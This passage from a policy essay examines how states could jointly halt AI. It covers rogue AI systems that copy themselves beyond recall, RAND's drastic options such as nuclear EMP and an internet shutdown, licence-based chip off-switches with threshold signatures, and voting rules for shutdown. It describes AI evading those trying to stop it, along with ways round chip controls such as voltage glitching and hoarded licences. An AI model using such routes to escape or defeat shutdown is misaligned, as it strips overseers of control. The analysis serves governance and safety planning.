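Once somebody has published or stolen the weights, or an AI system has copied itself to other computers, withdrawing the original model does not stop the copies. The same six levels still exist, but nobody knows whose account to close or which chip to disconnect.

Barnett and colleagues suggest looking for a rogue system through its internet addresses, or by recognising text it has written. It may have reached only a few data centres, but if many copies are running on home computers or across a network of hijacked machines, finding them all could be "effectively impossible". Governments could slow the spread by requiring identity checks at the cloud providers, financial services and freelance-work sites that a rogue AI might use to gain resources. Another idea is to make models that run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be of little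 use elsewhere, but Barnett and colleagues give it their lowest grade for technical readiness.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study by Michael Vermeer (2025), examines what would be left if these measures failed. It considers three things the United States might try alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that threatened catastrophe and had spread worldwide or was about to. Vermeer describes the damage they would do but does not put a price on it.

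The most destructive method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, the data centres might survive. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer thinks buildings that house large computing facilities may offer especially good shielding. The power grid could suffer badly, which might hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

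His second option is to shut down the internet, and he considers several ways to do it:

- Backbone companies could withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. The US government would need control of nearly all the largest ones at the same time, and most of them are probably outside the country.
- The United States could try to disable the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could simply use the numbers.
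- Crews could disconnect the places where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would still carry some.

Shutting down the internet could disrupt financial systems, public safety, traffic control and industrial equipment in critical infrastructure. The harm would depend on how long the outage lasted and how well people had prepared. The AI would still exist on the machines it had reached, and people would have to search for it without the internet.

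The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. Some would spread and use up the computing power it needs, and others would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative and could themselves escape control. He thinks the defenders would have one advantage, because they could give their tools whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find hardware wherever it could. A joint halt that had already turned off every large data centre would remove that advantage.

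Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution. There may therefore be no switch that works in the third case, whether one state controls it or many do. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Agreement between states would still help. Vermeer examined unilateral options because building cooperation from nothing takes too long in a crisis, but he argues that advance planning would let many governments act locally at once. Each could search its own networks and cut power to particular sites, which is far less damaging than any option he examined.

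### What a worldwide halt requires

Halting all large-scale AI work is a bigger task than stopping one system. The authorities must find the chips, turn them off and make sure they stay off. Barnett and colleagues grade the tools for this by technical readiness. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means deploying the tool would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

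The search for chips could start with sales records. Manufacturers and distributors can help trace past and future shipments, and inspectors can then count the chips in each data centre. Both methods are graded high for technical readiness, while moving chips into a small number of registered data centres is graded medium and chips that prove their own location are graded low. A method that is technically ready may still be politically infeasible. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon because each shipment makes the search harder. They cite a 2025 forecast that the computing power available for AI would grow tenfold in two years.

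They do not say in what order the data centres should power down. Order matters in other dangerous industries. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to close the plant down in steps. For AI, it would make sense to stop training first, since hospitals and other services don't depend on unfinished models, and to warn users before stopping the models they rely on. Rival states would probably also want to power down in matching steps, so that neither gave up its computing power before the other.

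Compliance is easiest to verify when everything is off, since inspectors can visit and tamper-resistant cameras can monitor sites between visits. If the agreement lets some work continue, someone has to distinguish permitted computing from forbidden computing on the same chips. Barnett and colleagues rate both software and special chip features poorly for this task, and they warn that software may be easier to subvert than the other methods. Governments therefore have to choose between a total shutdown, which is easier to verify but gives up all the benefits of AI, and a partial one that relies on immature tools.

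A ban on making new chips would be easier to check, because only dozens of factories make the most advanced chips, and rival governments could watch them by satellite and monitor their electricity use. Barnett and colleagues think a ban might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. It would not stop existing models, so it would not work as an emergency shutdown.

### Stopping by degrees

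A joint order need not be all or nothing. According to TechTarget, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the systems it covers to support throttling and suspension as well as a full shutdown. Throttling means slowing a system down, for example by limiting how many requests it can answer. An international version could have three steps:

1. Slow the system, or take away an agent's access to tools such as web browsers and payment accounts.
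2. Freeze training, including further training of finished models, while people go on using the models already in service.
3. Stop the running models.

Each step is more disruptive than the last, but states would not always want to take them in order. Freezing training addresses worries about what a larger model might be able to do, with little immediate disruption to the public. But it would not stop a finished model that is already attacking computer networks, so states would need to act on the running copies at once.

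The third step can itself cause harm. An office will cope without a drafting assistant for a day, but a hospital that uses AI to decide which scans a doctor reads first may fall behind with urgent patients, and a grid operator or bank may have to return to manual methods that few of its staff still practise. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez finds that such rules rarely define the term.

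The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of how disruptive a shutdown could be, though it involved security software rather than the loss of an AI model. The American company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some businesses needed days to recover. Restarting AI services might be simpler, since the computers themselves would still work. But CrowdStrike's customers knew that help was coming, whereas an AI halt could last for years.

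The disruption a halt causes also depends on which substitutes remain. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June, customers could still use its older ones or switch to a competitor. A halt covering every advanced model would remove both options.

Governments could exempt hospitals and power grids, but each exemption keeps a copy of the model running, and that copy could be the dangerous one. It would be safer to require essential services to maintain and practise a way of working without AI. The more these services depend on AI without a fallback, the more reluctant key holders will be to vote for the third step.

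### Why harmful systems usually keep running

Perez has also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and had two language models from rival companies classify each one independently. He settled their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He then removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

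In 972 cases, or 80% of the sample, nobody and nothing stopped the system. In 340 of these cases, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, about half of the sample, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had set one up. Some press accounts have overstated the share with no usable stop by reporting it as 80%.

In 506 of those 632 cases, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make others use it. The other 126 lacked the technology. Most of the 241 stops came from institutions, such as the company itself, a government agency or a court. Automatic cut-offs accounted for 32, and platforms or cloud providers for 34.

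These figures support the idea that writing clear powers into law would do more than developing better shutdown technology, but mostly for the most common harms in the database, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring. The result reverses for systems that act on their own over several steps, where 30 of the 35 cases without a stop lacked the technology. Most of those involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, the kind of system a joint shutdown would most likely target.

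The split between legal and technical causes is also uncertain. The two language models agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, and Perez has no measure of agreement on whether the cause was legal or technical. He counted harmful content spread through online platforms as a legal gap because he judged that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that worked across borders. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content in advance would classify many of those cases as technical.

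Perez's survey of existing rules is more directly relevant to a treaty. It covers forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system. None fully specifies how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again.

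## AI chips that need several parties' approval to run

If states vote to stop AI activity, somebody at each data centre still has to carry out the order. Chip designers could reduce that dependence by making AI chips that run only with a current licence, as in the pause-button proposal. If several states had to approve each licence, they would jointly control the chips, even in a country that ignored the vote. Researchers have worked out much of the engineering on paper, but no chipmaker sells such a chip.

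### How an operating licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple licensing scheme that a chipmaker could add by changing a chip's firmware, its built-in control code. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number, and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number. The chip holds the matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to create one.

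The chip then works through these steps:

1. When it starts up, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
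4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and without one it does no computing.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. Other versions would count operations or memory transfers instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a chip to keep running at reduced capacity after its licence expires, which would suit an order to slow down.

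### Stopping the chips by not renewing

To shut such chips down, the issuer withholds the next licence. A "stop" command would be easy to defeat, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block it. Blocking all communication with a chip that needs licences would also stop the next licence from arriving. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore consider expiring licences the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

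A shutdown takes full effect only when the chips' existing licences run out. If licences last a week and the issuer has just renewed them all, the chips can run for another week after the states decide to stop them. Owners might also save up licences to delay a shutdown, so Petrie suggests that the issuer ask each chip for signed proof that it has used its old ones before sending more.

Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but then a broken internet connection could stop them by accident. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Such licences would expire too slowly to stop an AI system that is already attacking computer networks, so somebody would still have to cut the power or close the accounts.

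Licences also change what the key holders vote on. They vote on whether the chips may continue, and the chips stop if too few say yes. If renewal takes k signatures out of n, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop the chips. With five key holders, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 |
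| 5 of 5 | 1 |

In the top row, a shutdown requires every state's agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests this version as a protection against abuse, since a licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running. In the bottom row, each state can stop every chip on its own.

A state that loses its key or cannot decide has the same effect as one that refuses. Under a 5-of-5 rule, one government's computer failure could therefore shut down AI worldwide. The number of approvals required (k) affects both how often the chips stop by mistake and how easily they stop when they should.

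### Splitting one signature among several states

The most direct way to require several signatures is to store every key holder's public key in the chip and have the chip count the valid signatures. Petrie's firmware proposal mentions requiring signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators. But the list of key holders may be hard to change. In his later hardware design, the factory wires the public keys permanently into the chip, so a state that joined later would have no key in the chips already in use.

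Cryptographers can avoid this by giving the chip a single public key and dividing the matching private key among the states. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method for dividing a key, called secret sharing, in 1979.

Suppose the private key is 7, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and adds it to the key once for state A, twice for state B and three times for state C, which gives 10, 13 and 16. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, so 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5, and the states receive 10, 2 and 5 respectively. These shares are the values of 7 + 3x modulo 11 at x = 1, 2 and 3, and the key is the value at x = 0.

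Any two states can now work backwards:

- A and B compare 10 and 2. Going from 10 to 2 on this clock takes three steps forward, so the random number was 3. Three steps back from A's 10 is 7.
- A and C compare 10 and 5, which are six steps apart. Their shares are two places apart in the sequence, so each place is worth three steps, and A again goes back to 7.
- B and C compare 2 and 5, which are three steps apart. B's share is two places after the key, so B goes back six steps from 2 and also arrives at 7.

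State A alone learns nothing about the key, because its share of 10 is consistent with every possible key. The key could be 7 with a random number of 3, or 6 with 4, or 0 with 10. Two shares are enough because two points determine a straight line. A scheme that requires three shares uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and the pattern continues for larger numbers of shares. Real keys are typically numbers with dozens of digits.

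Anyone who sees the recovered key can sign licences alone. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each state uses its share of the key to calculate part of the signature, and the parts combine into a complete signature without anyone assembling the key.

To illustrate this with the same numbers, let the licence be 4 and let "signing" mean multiplying it by the key, 7. The correct signature is 4 × 7 = 28, which is 6 on the eleven-hour clock. On that clock, the key equals twice A's share minus B's share. So A contributes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which is 3 on the clock, and B contributes −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3. Together they make 6, the correct signature. Anybody could find the key by division in this toy version, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse.

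States can also create the shares jointly, so that nobody ever knows the whole key. If membership changes, they can issue new shares of the same key without altering the chips. But unless the former members destroy enough of their old shares, they could still sign together.

Losing shares is as serious as having them stolen. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the states can lose one share and still issue licences. If they lose two and have no backups, no chip will ever receive another licence, whereas a thief who steals two can license every chip indefinitely. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not unlock them all.

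### The internet's root key

The internet's naming system for websites has depended on k-of-n control since 2010. It uses digital signatures to expose forged answers, and those signatures trace back to a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in secure devices at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

About four times a year, staff and volunteers gather at one of the sites for a filmed ceremony, where they use the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three of them must take part to activate the device. Restoring the key from a backup requires shares held by any five of seven other volunteers.

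These signatures expire, as chip licences would. If the ceremonies stopped, networks that check the signatures would eventually reject the naming system's answers, and their users would have trouble reaching most websites. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed an ICANN ceremony by several days. Two months later, when the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, some of them sent the keys to their safe-deposit boxes to ICANN's staff, who prepared nine months of signatures instead of three.

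The improvised root key ceremony worked because everyone involved wanted it to succeed. A government might want a ceremony for AI licences to fail, and would be unlikely to post its key to a rival. Each device also holds the whole root key, and ICANN's staff control the buildings where the devices are kept. States that distrusted each other would probably insist on threshold signatures, which split the key into shares, with each state keeping its share on its own territory.

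AI licences would also be too numerous to sign at ceremonies. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, each with a thousand separate circuits that each need two licences a day, or two billion licences daily. Each state would have to run an automatic signing service, and would vote to stop by switching it off.

### A processor that checks the rules

A plain licence controls only whether a chip runs, so it cannot stop a huge training run while allowing a hospital to use a finished model on the same kind of chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is meant to make that distinction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the main reports on the idea, which appeared in 2025.

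A flexHEG puts a second, smaller processor between the AI chip and the outside world. This guarantee processor can read the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. It can produce a signed statement about the chip's work, such as that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the developer's secrets. It can also block a run that would exceed the limit, or require a licence only for large runs.

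Both processors sit inside a sealed enclosure. If somebody tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys and may also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could set it off remotely.

Rival states may not trust a processor that one of them designed. They could review an existing design together or create a new one, but Aarne and Petrie also describe an arrangement that needs less cooperation. Each bloc designs and makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and everything passes through both. If the two outputs differ, the device locks. A bloc would then gain little from a hidden flaw in its own processor, because the other bloc's processor would produce a different output.

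Both sides must still trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting it inside several nested enclosures, with different blocs making different layers. Countries outside the blocs could rely on the device as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. The duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

Requiring the two processors' outputs to match also makes the device easier to stop than to run, because either processor can lock it by producing a wrong answer, by fault or on purpose. The requirement protects against a bloc that secretly wants to exceed the limits, but less so against one that wants to disable its rival's chips.

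### How states would change the rules

States will want to change the rules as AI develops and as they find mistakes. An appendix to Aarne and Petrie's report examines who should be able to do this. In their basic arrangement, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign any new version of the rules. Each version expires after a set time, perhaps three months, measured by a clock in the device. The device then locks unless its owner has installed a new version. If the approvers cannot agree on one, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

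Requiring every approver's signature makes it hard for a few states to use the rules against another, but it also lets the least cautious approver set how much risk the world accepts. If four states want to halt large training runs and the fifth thinks the danger is exaggerated, the fifth can block the new rule. Adding approvers makes such a holdout more likely and slows negotiations. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a voice without giving each a veto.

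The alternative is a supermajority, in which k of n votes can change the rules and some states may have more votes than others. Major states would probably resist this unless they had enough votes to block a change. If seven of ten votes suffice, a state needs four votes to block alone. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, or three, but the other seven votes could then still pass the change.) If a state had no veto, the others could vote to slow a chip or model that it mainly used, or threaten to do so unless it shared its technology. A state might still accept this risk if it thought another state was a more likely target.

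Each version expires, so an owner can't ignore a new rule forever. Without expiry, a government could promise to update its chips, wait until its rivals had updated theirs, and then be the only one able to break the new rules. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly.

Lifetimes also determine how fast a shutdown can happen. Even if every approver signs a ban on large training runs today, an owner with a recently updated device may be able to delay installing it for almost three months. A faster shutdown would need shorter lifetimes or a separate licence that expires within days.

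### When the parties deadlock

Without extensions, any approver could stop the whole system by refusing to sign the next version, which gives each one strong bargaining power. The danger is greatest if a state has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could then lock everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

Extensions reduce this danger, but they also create a less obvious way to trigger a shutdown. Suppose five states are the approvers, and new rules need all five signatures while an extension needs three. Any one state can stop the others from adopting a halt as a new rule. But three states can force a halt by refusing to sign new rules or an extension, because the other two cannot extend the current rules before they expire.

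If a single signature could extend the old version, it would take all five states to stop the chips this way, but cheating would be easier. A state could publicly sign a strict new rule, then quietly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie discuss several remedies:

- Require more signatures for an extension, which gives a smaller group the power to let the chips lock.
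- Have chips report which version they are running. A state could still claim that some had been lost in transit while it used them in a secret data centre.
- Keep each approver's private key inside a device that will not sign two conflicting versions, an idea that needs more research.

A lockdown could be less drastic if the devices reverted to a fallback set of rules, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. These rules would always allow certain kinds of computing, such as work on small clusters of chips with slow connections to the outside. They could also allow specific models that authorities had signed as safe. Hospitals could then keep using an approved model during a deadlock while large training runs stopped.

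A fallback would make a joint shutdown much easier to tolerate, but it is difficult to design. Nobody can reliably force owners to fix a loophole later, so it could be permanent. A model that seemed safe when the authorities approved it might also turn out to be dangerous, and the fallback would protect it from the shutdown.

Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. The easiest way to build one is to let owners choose whether to install new versions, since they would install only those that gave them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie imagine using a ratchet after a serious AI incident. The first chips would allow very little, and the states would add exceptions as they learned which kinds of work were safe. A ratchet therefore suits the restart after a halt, but it cannot trigger another halt because the states cannot withdraw permissions. They also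 cannot force owners to install security fixes.

| Arrangement | What the chips do if the parties cannot agree |
|---|---|
| All approvers must sign; no extensions | Lock when the current rules expire |
| A majority can extend the current rules | Run under the old rules if a majority signs; otherwise lock |
| Any one approver can extend the current rules | Run under the old rules unless every approver refuses |
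| Fallback ruleset | Continue small or pre-approved work; stop everything else |
| Ratchet with voluntary updates | Run under the existing limits indefinitely |

Some people might think a lockdown during a deadlock is the right result, because they believe developers should not build something so consequential without every major state's consent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more workable if it applied only to chips for research and development, and finished models ran on separate, more limited chips.

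### Giving each bloc a veto over the other's chips

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a mutual veto on compute, which would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI hardware. For example, most of bloc A's chips might need regular licences from bloc B, and most of bloc B's chips might need them from bloc A. Either bloc could then stop the other without a vote or an agreed finding of danger, so they would need to agree only to keep their chips running.

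The approval requirement is meant to preserve the balance of power. A state falling behind in AI could threaten a veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Aarne and Petrie do not expect anyone to use the veto regularly. They describe the arrangement as a less explosive version of the standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Withholding a licence is less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre, and the owner can restart the chips once the dispute is over.

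Withholding licences would still be a severe threat. If bloc A withheld its licences, bloc B would probably do the same, and both would lose services that people relied on. The bloc that depended more on AI would suffer more and have a strong reason to stockpile chips that needed no foreign licence. Either bloc could also use its veto in disputes unrelated to AI, such as a trade war.

A narrower veto could cover only new kinds of frontier training runs, or much larger deployments of existing models. Ordinary users would notice little if one bloc objected. But the guarantee processor would have to recognise which runs were of a new kind, and Aarne and Petrie expect this version to be harder to build.

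### Old chips, tampering and time

These controls work only on chips that have them, and the quickest way to add them to chips already sold is a firmware update. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a licence system could be ready within a year for chips with certain common security features. Nvidia's H100 appeared to have these features, according to Nvidia's documentation. The manufacturer would have to help, because the chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Owners would also have to install the update, perhaps as a condition of keeping their warranty or buying more chips.

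Firmware is weaker against someone with physical access to the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature. On an unprotected chip, this can make the check wrongly succeed and allow altered firmware to run.

Petrie's 2025 hardware design tries to make such attacks impractical by putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit checks licences independently and also does ordinary work the chip needs, such as directing data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without disrupting that work. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

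The design is mainly meant to defeat a secret project with about a billion dollars to spend on unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A joint shutdown would also have to withstand attacks by governments, and Petrie treats this as a more ambitious goal. A government might hold the chips for years and might have influenced the factory that made them.

Inspectors could check for sabotage at the factory by testing a random sample of devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that closely examining one device in a thousand would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. That is a useful deterrent, though a determined state might accept the risk.

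Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a flexHEG to all the leading chip designs. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make older ones obsolete for frontier development. If manufacturers started now, in December 2026, the older chips would become obsolete for that purpose between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data-centre projects planned for this decade.

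Even then, the older chips could still run finished models, so governments would need to register them and track large stocks. Replacing a server's network card with one that also acts as a guarantee processor could help, but an attacker could disconnect the card more easily than a processor built into the chip.

The cost may be a smaller obstacle than the delay. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. A country with its own chip industry could still leave the arrangement gradually by making chips without the controls.

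### What exists in late 2026

Commercial systems can now help establish which chips a customer has and where they are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software for this purpose. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

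Fleet Intelligence relies on a digital certificate that Nvidia builds into each data-centre chip at the factory, as CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains. The software collects measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate, and sends them to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia and US officials can then check whether the chips are where the export licence requires them to be. A joint licence system would need something similar, since its issuers must know which chips they are licensing. But Fleet Intelligence is accountable to one company and one government, and its announced purpose is to prevent smuggling.

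American legislation also focuses on smuggling. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none. The committee's version did not require remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

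Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had offered a version as an amendment to the defence bill in June. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga (2026) specifies that the text does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require anything that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing restricts a chip to a particular area.) The wording does not forbid a kill switch. The amendment also does not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States.

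## How many parties must agree, and to what

A joint shutdown can go wrong in two ways. In a missed alarm, the danger is real but the states fail to stop it. In a false alarm, they stop AI activity when there is no danger. Requiring more states to agree makes false alarms rarer but missed alarms more common.

### Five key holders

Suppose five key holders each vote to stop when they think they see a danger. Each independently recognises a real danger with probability 0.8 and wrongly sees one with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the outcome depends on the voting rule.

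The binomial formula gives the probability that at least k of n states vote to stop:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

Here p is the probability that any one state votes to stop, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i states out of n. Under a 4-of-5 rule, if the danger is real and p is 0.8, the probability of exactly four votes is 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2, or 0.41, and the probability of all five is 0.8^5, or 0.33, for a total of 0.74. Setting p to 0.05 instead gives the probability of a false alarm.

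| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a false alarm when there is no danger | Chance of stopping a real danger if one state always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 33% | About 3 in 10 million | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3 in 100,000 | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | About 1 in 860 | 82% |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | About 1 in 44 | 97% |
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 23% | 99.8% |

Under unanimity, the five states would miss two out of three real dangers, far more than any one of them would miss alone. A 3-of-5 vote would miss fewer real dangers than a single state and raise fewer false alarms. Unanimity also gets worse as more states join. Ten equally accurate states would unanimously recognise a real danger only 11% of the time, and twenty about 1%.

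Safety engineers face the same choice when several sensors monitor one machine. According to *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), they often act when two out of three sensors agree. With the numbers above, a 2-of-3 rule would stop 90% of real dangers and give a false alarm in 0.7% of harmless cases. The paper warns that voting can miss a problem that only one specialised component can detect. Similarly, one government might have the only spy in the right laboratory, and unless it could convince the others, its vote would trigger a shutdown only under a 1-of-n rule.

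### States that will not vote against their own laboratories

A government may recognize the danger and still vote no because its own leading laboratory would have to close. The last column of the table shows how each rule performs with one such government. The unanimity rule can never trigger a shutdown, and the 4-of-5 rule now misses more dangers than it stops.

The United States and China might both always refuse to agree to a shutdown, since they have the most to lose. With two states that always refuse, the 3-of-5 rule would stop only 51% of real dangers and the 4-of-5 rule would stop none. A rule must therefore allow at least as many refusals as there are states with a strong reason to refuse. This is hard to arrange when those are also the states whose membership matters most.

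### When everyone has the same information

States often share intelligence, and then their mistakes are no longer independent. Five governments that all rely on the same intercepted message will all be wrong if the message is a forgery.

Suppose that in half of all cases the five states rely on a single source, which is as accurate as one state, and so all vote the same way. In the other half they judge independently, as before. Under unanimity, the chance of a false alarm rises from about 3 in 10 million to 2.5%, an 80,000-fold increase. The chance of stopping a real danger also rises, to 56%, because states with the same information agree more easily. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the chance of stopping a real danger falls from 94% to 87%.

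In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) found that as voters' errors become almost perfectly correlated, every k-of-n rule gives the same result as asking one voter. With partial correlation, extra voters help only up to a point. In their model, if each member is right 80% of the time and the correlation between members' underlying judgements is 0.5, an infinitely large committee deciding by majority is still wrong about 12% of the time.

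They also measured 174,384 votes by 28 AI language models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, and repeated answers from a single model were usually nearly identical. Governments may err together more or less often than this. But if they all asked similar AI models to assess the evidence, they would probably share some of the models' mistakes.

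Unanimous agreement can be a sign that the alarm is false. For instance, someone may have sent forged evidence to every capital. If states share a source mainly when the alarm is false, a vote of four to one for shutdown may be better evidence of danger than a vote of five to none, because the dissent suggests that the states did not all rely on the same source.

### What each mistake costs

The best rule also depends on how often the danger is real and how much damage each mistake does. Li and Hai combine these in one number, κ (the Greek letter kappa). For a shutdown it would be:

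κ = (probability of no danger × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (probability of danger × cost of a missed alarm)

The best rule has the lowest value of the missed-alarm probability plus κ times the false-alarm probability. Suppose the danger is real in one of every hundred cases that the five states vote on, and they judge independently. The best rules are then:

| Cost of the two mistakes | Best rule |
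|---|---|
| A missed alarm is more than about 3,000 times as costly | 1 of 5 |
| A missed alarm is about 40 to 3,000 times as costly | 2 of 5 |
| A missed alarm is less than 40 times as costly, or a false alarm is up to about twice as costly | 3 of 5 |
| A false alarm is about 2 to 140 times as costly | 4 of 5 |
| A false alarm is more than about 140 times as costly | 5 of 5 |

Someone who thinks a missed alarm could mean human extinction should therefore prefer a rule that lets one or two states trigger a shutdown. But because real dangers are rare, most of those shutdowns would be false alarms. The share would be about 96% under a 1-of-5 rule and 69% under 2-of-5, compared with 11% under 3-of-5. After twenty false alarms, governments might well ignore the next alarm.

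The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied a similar choice without assuming that the voters want the same thing. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), describes a person choosing a voting rule for a group before knowing what the group will vote on. The person considers both the expected harm from decisions they oppose and the time and effort spent bargaining. The expected harm is greatest when any single member can act for everyone and falls to zero under unanimity, while the time and effort increase as more members have to agree. The person chooses the rule that minimizes the total of the two.

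Bargaining becomes especially difficult near unanimity. If a group needs only three votes out of five and one member demands too much, the others can seek another member's vote. If it needs all five, nobody is replaceable, and the most stubborn member gets the best deal. A state could trade the last vote needed for a shutdown for trade concessions or advanced chips. In an emergency, the AI could also do damage while the states negotiate.

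At the opposite extreme, a 1-of-n rule would let any one country order a shutdown. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to his own street and all the taxpayers share the bill, so the town repairs its streets too much. A country without an AI industry would be in a similar position to those residents, since it could order a shutdown and leave most of the cost to others.

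Buchanan and Tullock argue in "The Rule of Unanimity", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching a decision took no time or effort. But a veto over a shutdown protects a state only from an unwanted stop, and other states can still build AI that threatens it. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that full protection would require everyone's consent to private actions as well as collective ones. For AI, every state would have to approve every other state's training runs.

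### Agreeing to stop and agreeing to continue

Whether a unanimity requirement is cautious depends on whether the states are voting to stop or to continue. If all must agree to continue, any one state can force a stop, as with the chip licences in the previous section.

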